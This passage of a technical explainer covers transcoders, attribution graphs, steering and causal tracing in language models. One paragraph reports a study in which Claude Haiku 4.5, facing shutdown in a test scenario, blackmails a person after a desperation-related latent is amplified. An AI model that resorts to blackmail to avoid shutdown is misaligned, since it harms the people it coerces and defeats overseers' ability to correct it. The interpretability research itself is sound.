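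To show that the model uses a latent, we have to look at the latent's effect on the model's predictions. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting a full stop. Latents from an SAE trained on a random model can't pass this test, because a random model makes no sensible predictions to disrupt. Even a latent that passes belongs to only one way of dividing up the activation, and an SAE with another seed or width might divide it differently.

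## Tracing features through the whole model

A dictionary for one layer shows which features are active there, but not what activated them or how they affect later layers. SAEs are poorly suited to tracing these connections because an MLP lies between the latents of one layer and those of the next. Its nonlinear neurons make the effect of one latent on another depend on everything else that is active.

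Transcoders avoid this problem by imitating the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input $h$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(h) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is an activation rule such as TopK or JumpReLU, and training keeps most of the latents in $z$ at zero. The only nonlinear step is now inside each latent. If we also hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, only additions and matrix multiplications connect one latent's output to the next latent's input, so we can compute a single weight between the two.

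### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, so a separate transcoder for each layer finds the same concept again and again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. They therefore developed the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

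$$a^{k} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{k}\,x^{k}), \qquad \hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

where $x^k$ is the stream at layer $k$ and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$. This reduced the seven Copenhagen steps to latents in layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but training takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters and over 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

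### Building the graph

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation scales, and hold these fixed in the replacement. They also add an error term at every position and layer, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

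The corrected model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. Shi and colleagues point out that the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so this match is not evidence that the transcoder is right.

The attribution graph has a node for each input token, active latent, error term and likely output token. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

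$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$, added up over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its input, before the activation rule.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a latent promoting "Austin" has a threshold of 3. A Texas latent with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "capital" latent contributes 1.5, an error term contributes 1, and an inhibiting latent contributes −0.5. The total is 4, so the "Austin" latent is active. Without the Texas latent, the total would be 2, and the "Austin" latent would switch off instead of falling to half its value. The edges add up exactly to a latent's input, but you also need the threshold to predict the effect of removing one.

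Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to sum to 1. In the example, the Texas latent's share is 2/5 = 0.4. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and if $\hat A$ is the matrix of shares, the total over paths of every length is

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

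By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and then, in the remaining graph, the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. They then group latents with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough.

### From Dallas to Austin

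In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

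The graph contained both. In one path, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which then activated latents that promote the output "Austin". In another, "capital" latents activated a group that promotes capitals in general, and this group also fed into the "Austin" latents. A shortcut ran from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues tested these paths in Haiku itself by setting each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

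Lindsey and colleagues then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and got a matching graph, with "California" latents in the middle step where the "Texas" ones had been. On the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although the latents for places that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

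*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features in this test belong to the transcoder, but swapping them changes the original model's output. The swap is therefore good evidence that Haiku itself represents the state in a form that later layers can use to find a capital. It doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because the researchers chose how strongly to inject California.

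Changes in other latents are weaker evidence than changes in the output. The method holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer are guaranteed to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the model's output as the most important check.

### How much of the model the graphs cover

Without the error terms, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million latents, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

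The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input tokens rather than to error terms. In a pair of graphs that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly explained nodes, was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78. The cross-layer transcoder therefore helps mostly by producing unbroken paths.

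Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Some of the failures have clear causes:

- The graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they can show that a head copied "Sally" but not why it attended there. The later work on pairs of features addresses this gap.
- On a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why Haiku refused.
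- Graphs show only active latents. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that familiar names suppress, and their silence can be the reason it answers at all.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the graphs predict what happens in the original model. The influence of one latent on another, as computed from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent on the second. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences compounded over further layers, so a short link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

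### Open replications

Other groups have rebuilt the method on open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes the public library Circuit Tracer, a second library from EleutherAI and an internal version at Goodfire. By then, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, but the mechanisms were often less striking because the models were smaller. Cross-layer transcoders again did better than per-layer ones, but not dramatically. *CLT-Forge* (2026) adds another open library for training cross-layer transcoders.

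Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a later year, and earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting one. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that a cross-layer transcoder found relevant latents without the earlier study's hand-designed experiments. However, the mechanism was less clear in these latents. One influential latent promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11, which resembles a lookup table entry more than a comparison between years. Goodfire chose the latents using a single prompt, which may partly explain these results.

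Addition is a similar case. Other researchers have evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs show latents for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in the original model. They also compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

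*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is the largest study of this kind on open models. It tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model has to take account of "accountant" before writing it. The graphs contained "accountant" latents. Setting such latents to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases they had got wrong. Only the largest model reliably produced "an".

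The open Qwen models showed less longer-range planning than Haiku. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had found latents for the rhyme "rabbit" that were active before the second line of a couplet began and influenced how the model wrote that line. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line towards it. The method worked on the Qwen models, but its findings in Haiku may not be typical of smaller models.

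### The same output by a different route

The main objection to this approach is that a transcoder can learn to produce the right output through a different computation from the one the original model uses. An SAE only has to describe what an activation contains, but a transcoder replaces a computation, and many different computations can give the same result.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input:

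$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned a latent that responds specifically to $p$ and outputs $p$, although nothing in the original network treats that input specially. The sparsity penalty favours this memorised solution because it needs only one active latent on $p$, while the faithful solution needs three.

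The outputs agree on $p$ but can differ close to it. Suppose the special latent computes $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$ and is the only active latent. On $p$, it correctly gives 1 for each of the first three outputs. If the first input falls to 0.8, the correct outputs are $(0.8, 1, 1)$, but the latent gives $(0.8, 0.8, 0.8)$.

A possible remedy is to compare derivatives as well as outputs. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes with each input. When Olah penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's, the memorising latent disappeared, though some other latents remained slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition probably adds small, meaningless entries to the Jacobian.

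Olah also argues that the problem may be limited because each transcoder replaces only one step, and its output has to match the real MLP's at every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably running the same algorithm.

That defence is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, which can write the result of a later step straight from an early layer. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. With true as 1 and false as −1, the first layer computes

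$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad u_4 = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

and the second computes $\text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 - 1)$, which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

Their cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Four first-layer latents each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from this transcoder would show one step instead of the network's two, whereas per-layer transcoders kept the second step.

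The usual penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of a latent's output vectors joined into one. If an active latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt 4 = 2$, while four separate latents writing one such vector each would have lengths that sum to 4. Once an early latent is active, using it to produce later layers' outputs as well adds little to the penalty.

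Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. They also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B's completion of the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which also responded to unrelated lists and could change the output to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such latents and made the completion look like pure memorisation.

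Lange and colleagues concede that nobody knows which graph is right, since the per-layer transcoders could have invented the extra step. They also note that a lookup table is easy to learn for 16 possible inputs but may be impossible for real text. One reader of their post argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy example hadn't shown. Another suggested that the transcoder might have missed one feature in the licence case. Lange and colleagues replied that the penalty makes such misses systematic. They would prefer to fix this by penalising the output vectors separately, but a reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers.

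Ameisen and colleagues had already recognised the risk. In their Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not show this. To address the risk, they test each proposed mechanism in the original model, as with the California swap. The bias that Lange and colleagues describe makes chains look shorter than they are, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more suspect, because a transcoder that skips steps could produce it even if Haiku always uses the Texas step.

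### Tracing neurons directly

Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. They don't have to train a transcoder, and the neurons account for the whole MLP output, so there are no error terms. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than dictionaries, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices.

One choice was to measure the MLP's hidden units, where the nonlinear function acts. Earlier work had often used the entries of the MLP's output vector as "neurons", and switching to the hidden units made circuits about 100 times smaller. The other choice was to compute attributions with RelP instead of integrated gradients, which can be noisy and needed ten backward passes in the researchers' setup. RelP needs one pass. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient computed after freezing the attention patterns, the normalisation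 scales and the curved part of each neuron's activation function.

It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values. The earlier neuron with a gate value of 3 and an up value of −2 had an activation of about −5.7. Without halving, each of the two inputs would get credit for the full −5.7, a total of −11.4. Halving gives each about −2.9, so the credits add up to the neuron's activation.

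Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE latents on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example choosing "are" after "The parents". They kept the highest-scoring units and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing those neurons disabled the behaviour almost completely. SAE-latent circuits of the same size did about as well. The task is simple, and the comparison didn't include cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did clearly worse than both kinds of transcoder. Arora and colleagues object that this earlier work tested neurons only after setting their weak activations to zero, and never ran the same tracing method on ordinary neurons.

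The Dallas question gave a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tracing found 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups as in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing each group's activations altered the top answer as expected, except for the group representing "state". In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The agreement between two methods on two different models is encouraging, but the researchers knew the Haiku result when they picked the 23 neurons. They also say that full circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

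The two approaches may overlap more than they appear to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open per-layer transcoders and found many latents whose input and output directions both closely matched a single neuron. In late layers, these latents often accounted for more than half of all latent activations. They were also the most likely to reappear when training started from a different seed.

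Shabalin and Piotrowski applied Olah's Jacobian comparison to Gemma 3 4B. The whole transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real MLP's. The neuron-like latents alone scored equally high, while the rest reached only about 0.05. So the transcoder matches the MLP's computation mostly through latents that copy its neurons. The other latents could still be right despite their low scores, since superposition could distort the comparison.

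Transcoders do better than neurons on some measures. At the sparsity people normally use, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than those built from TopK transcoders. Transcoders are also much better at isolating narrow concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, but the transcoder combined small groups of neurons into latents specific to the colour.

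## Editing features while the model runs

A traced circuit predicts what the model would do if a feature in the circuit were stronger, weaker or absent. Swapping "Texas" for "California" tested one such prediction. Researchers edit the activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged, so the model returns to normal as soon as they stop. They call these edits steering when the aim is to change the model's behaviour.

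If later layers use a latent as its label suggests, activating it on a text where it is normally inactive should make the model behave as if the labeled concept were present. The label is based only on texts where the latent is already active, so it could easily fail this test.

### Three kinds of edit

Let $h$ be the residual stream vector at one position. The simplest edit adds a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

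$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction can be a latent's decoder direction, a neuron's output vector, or a difference in means, which is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't.

Clamping fixes a latent at a chosen value. With an SAE, the activation is the sum of a reconstruction and an error, $h = \hat h + e$. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, fixing it at $t$ and leaving everything else alone gives

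$$h' = \hat h + (t - f_i)\,d_i + e = h + (t - f_i)\,d_i$$

So clamping also adds a direction, but the amount added at each token depends on how active the latent already was. Multiplying a latent by a constant sets $t$ to a constant multiple of $f_i$, so it does nothing where the latent is inactive. Setting $t = 0$ is ordinary ablation. Zhang and colleagues note that the operation is the same whether people use it to diagnose a behaviour or to steer it.

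Projection removes a direction completely. If $v$ has length 1,

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

This needs no SAE, and afterwards a component that reads only along $v$ always gets zero.

### Why the error term has to stay

If someone edits the latent but passes on only the new reconstruction, the result is $h + (t - f_i)\,d_i - e$, so the edit also removes everything the dictionary did not capture. Even setting a latent to the value it already has would change the activation.

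The deleted reconstruction error can be large, up to 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs. If the output changes after an edit like this, the missing error may be the cause, not the change to the latent.

Templeton and colleagues keep the error term, as does *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026). The formula that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* leaves it out. If their code follows the formula, some of the incoherent text they report may come from poor reconstruction. Their comparisons between latents in the same SAE are safer, since the same reconstruction error would affect every latent.

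### One edit, worked through

In the earlier two-neuron example, "queens" had the activation $(1.0,\ 2.0)$. An SAE with an L1 penalty gave the plural latent an activation of 1.9 and the female latent 0.9, leaving a reconstruction error of $(0.02,\ 0.14)$. Suppose a later neuron reads a third feature, "royal", along the direction $(0.28,\ 0.96)$, which has a dot product of 0.6 with the female direction $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$.

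We want to remove "female" from "queens". The table gives the reading along each direction after different edits.

| Edit | Activation | Plural | Female | Royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.00, 2.00) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.20 |
| Clamp female to 0 | (1.54, 1.28) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.66 |
| Clamp female to 0, drop the error | (1.52, 1.14) | 1.9 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Project out female | (1.60, 1.20) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.60 |

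Clamping leaves 0.1 of "female" behind because the L1 penalty made the latent's activation too small. Dropping the error removes that remainder, but it also lowers "plural", which is unrelated to the edit.

All three edits weaken "royal". Clamping moves the activation by −0.9 units along the female direction, so the royal reading changes by −0.9 × 0.6 = −0.54. If the later neuron fires only above 2, it no longer fires, and someone who saw the output change might wrongly conclude that the original output depended on "female".

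Projection can also damage activations that don't contain the feature. An activation of $(0.28,\ 0.96)$ contains one unit of "royal" and nothing else, but its female reading is 0.6 because the two directions overlap. Projecting out "female" reduces the royal reading from 1 to 0.64. Clamping a latent to zero changes nothing on texts where the latent is already inactive, so it is more selective, provided the dictionary has the right latent.

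### The Golden Gate Bridge at different strengths

The best-known edit of this kind used the Golden Gate Bridge latent of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues clamped latents at every token position and expressed the clamped values as multiples of the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data.

Setting the bridge latent to ten times its maximum made Sonnet identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For latents in general, values within the normal range seldom had a noticeable effect. The researchers suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related latents together, and they were changing only one. At around a hundred times the maximum, positive or negative, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

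Large doses probably fail partly because they disturb unrelated features. Suppose a latent has a normal maximum of 10 in a stream with 4,096 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 0.016. Clamping the latent at its maximum shifts the reading along an unrelated direction by up to about 0.16. At ten times the maximum the shift is 1.6, and at a hundred times it is 16, which is more than most features would reach on their own. Layers also rescale the stream before they read it, so one huge term shrinks everything else, including the content of the prompt.

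The right strength for an edit varies between latents. Setting the latent for errors in code to three times its maximum activation made Sonnet invent an error message for a correct program. Setting the same latent to minus five times its maximum made Sonnet give the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. With an addition latent at five times its maximum, Sonnet answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function returns the sum.

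I find the addition result more convincing than the bridge result. Adding enough of almost any bridge-related vector might make a model talk about bridges, but we should expect a wrong answer of exactly 3 if later layers use the latent to determine which operation the function performs. Both edits push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, so they are weak evidence of how much either latent matters at its normal strength.

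### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Removing features can also be useful, and choosing the strength of the edit is less of a problem because latents are often zero anyway. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed features to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong thing.

Researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do well by detecting gender. They then tested it on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. It named the right profession 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it answered "professor" for men and "nurse" for women 87.4% of the time.

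Their repair method, SHIFT, first finds the latents that most influence the classifier. A person then reads text that activates each one and marks the latents that are irrelevant to the task, in this case mostly ones about gender. Finally, SHIFT sets the marked latents to zero whenever the model runs.

| Classifier | Right profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| With the marked latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
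| Retrained with those latents removed | 93.1% | 52.0% |

The last version was as good as a classifier trained on balanced data, which got 93.0%. Marks and colleagues achieved this without any biographies of female professors or male nurses, the data that someone with a biased dataset would lack. Linear probes had beaten SAEs at detecting harmful prompts, but nobody could have fitted a probe for gender alone to this training set, because gender and profession were perfectly correlated in it.

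The method depends on a person recognising the unwanted latents, and gender is easy to recognise. It also can't remove what the dictionary misses. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) built circuits for the same task and treated the SAE's errors as part of the computation. Some of the nodes that affected the classifier were error terms, which have no examples that a person could read and judge.

### Features that detect and features that produce

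A latent can respond reliably to a concept but be useless for making the model talk about it. Arad and colleagues measured these two roles separately on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each latent's direction promotes most.

The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they activated the latent strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and took the listed token that then ranked highest. If $p$ is this token's probability, $r$ its rank among all tokens and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the score is the amount by which the edit raises

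$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, it was the other way round.

Two of their examples, both with a story that begins "She saw a", show what this means for steering:

| Strength | "hair" latent, layer 22 (input 0, output 0.81) | "primary" latent, layer 8 (input 0.82, output near 0) |
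|---|---|---|
| Low | No effect | No effect |
| Medium | A girl in a crowd with messy hair | A teacher, which Arad and colleagues count as no effect |
| High | "hair" over and over | Mostly "school" over and over |

At a high dose, the "primary" latent made Gemma continue as if the previous word had been "primary", which is often followed by "school". Editing a detector changes how the model interprets its input, and editing Sonnet's addition latent similarly changed how Sonnet interpreted what the code did. A detector can therefore be the right latent to edit when testing whether the model uses some piece of information, even if it is the wrong one for making the model bring up a topic.

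Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. This may be because the logit lens works badly there, not because those latents do nothing. Sonnet's bridge latent came from the middle of the model and steered very well. A high output score is good evidence that steering with a latent will work, but latents with low scores may also work.

### Looking at what a feature connects to

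A feature usually affects the output through other features, so it makes sense to examine those. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic described two transcoder latents that are both active when a model has to name the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and promote green-related tokens in the output. Inhibiting the second latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the first had no effect on the answer.

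The two latents had very different downstream connections. The first connected to latents for hexadecimal colour codes, such as the digits in `#6dbe5b`. The second connected to latents for colour names in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers therefore tested the first latent by asking the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Both latents therefore affect the output, but the label "green" was too coarse to show how their effects differ.

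The researchers ranked connections by their virtual weights, adjusted for how often the two connected latents are active together. Without such an adjustment, interference weights could rank above the connections that matter on real text.

To test the idea more broadly, they made ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked each group from most to least likely to steer. A score of 0 means it always put the right latent first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

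| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and favoured output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the examples people normally use to label a latent were barely better than guessing when the candidates looked alike. Downstream connections helped, but the ranking was far from reliable even with all the information. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic calls these results preliminary.

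The same approach also identified a latent that can cause blackmail. In one test, an AI assistant that is about to be shut down finds evidence of an affair that it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Among several latents related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation, not just discussing it. Adding that latent's direction made Haiku blackmail the person, while adding any of the others did not.

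### Against prompting and simple baselines

Prompting can also make a model talk about a bridge. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering with prompting, fine-tuning and simpler vectors. Each method has to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

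The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. A model edited so strongly that it repeats "hair" forever scores 0 even though it includes the concept, and a model that ignores the concept also scores 0.

In the steering tests of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, prompting scored 0.894 on average across two sizes of Gemma 2, compared with 0.239 for difference in means and 0.165 for SAE latents. SAEs also did poorly on the benchmark's separate test of concept detection. The models got worse at following instructions as steering strength increased.

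Templeton and colleagues had earlier compared steering with latents to steering with difference-in-means vectors built from a few examples. Latents worked about as well in two cases and clearly better in the other five. But the researchers had picked all seven cases because steering with the latent already worked, so the comparison favoured latents. The AxBench result is better evidence about typical performance.

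Some of the SAEs' poor score comes from how people chose the latents. AxBench relied on labels from the website Neuronpedia, which language models mostly write from the text that activates a latent, so it could easily pick detectors for a test of production. Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark on the 9-billion-parameter model and discarded latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
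|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered latents perform almost as well as LoRA, which needs training examples for each concept. At layer 31, though, most of the improvement came before filtering, so something else in the rerun must have helped. The filter also drops weak latents without replacing them, so it doesn't help someone whose concept has only a weak latent.

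Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They checked how well the share of tokens on which each latent was active predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best matches that passed some further filters. They also chose a strength for each latent from values between 100 and 575.

With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but below prompting. Prompting improved too, so some of the gain probably came from simpler concepts. But on the rating for including the concept, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed, which suggests that the new labels correctly described what the latents do. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so a label checked against real data may be enough. These results cover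 only the 50 clearest matches, so they may not hold for an average latent.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour didn't give the best set for steering, across several tasks and steering methods. An SAE often splits a concept over several latents, and those that pointed in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. A short list of top scorers can therefore miss useful latents.

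Prompting is a better choice than steering for someone who just wants a chatbot to mention baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. But a prompt can't test whether a particular latent has the effect its label describes, because a prompt changes the whole computation at once.

A good AxBench score also doesn't show that steering left the model's other behaviours unchanged. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well steering reduces bias, harmful output and hallucination, and how it affects other behaviours, such as sycophancy.

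### Steering with the model's own neurons

Steering may not require SAEs. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap steered open-weight models by adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using their top activating passages, their automated descriptions and the tokens that the J-lens gives for their output vectors. These vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did, and required no dictionary or labelled examples.

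This fits the results on choosing latents, because Shone and Dunlap looked at a neuron's output as well as what makes it fire. The sign of the activation also matters, because the neuron that promotes "John" does so when its activation is negative. Adding a positive multiple of its output vector should therefore make "John" less likely.

The result also makes successful steering weaker evidence for SAEs in particular. If a neuron's vector and a latent's direction both steer the model towards a concept, the experiment doesn't show which of them is the unit the model uses. It may be neither, since a vector can steer the model if it overlaps enough with whatever later layers read. For someone who mainly wants to change behaviour, neurons are easier to start with, because training a dictionary takes a lot of compute.

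## Editing weights to change a fact

Editing a model's weights changes it permanently, whereas the effect of steering lasts only while it is applied. The best-known weight edits change one fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Successful edits seemed to confirm that models store facts in particular MLPs in the middle layers, but later experiments reproduced those edits and undermined that conclusion.

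### Tracing a fact to a layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where the model stores facts. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. With noise on "Space Needle", the model probably no longer completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Restoring one activation in the noisy run to its clean value may bring the answer back, and the activation's effect is the rise in the probability of "Seattle".

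Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

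Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs read a representation of the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

### The MLP as a memory

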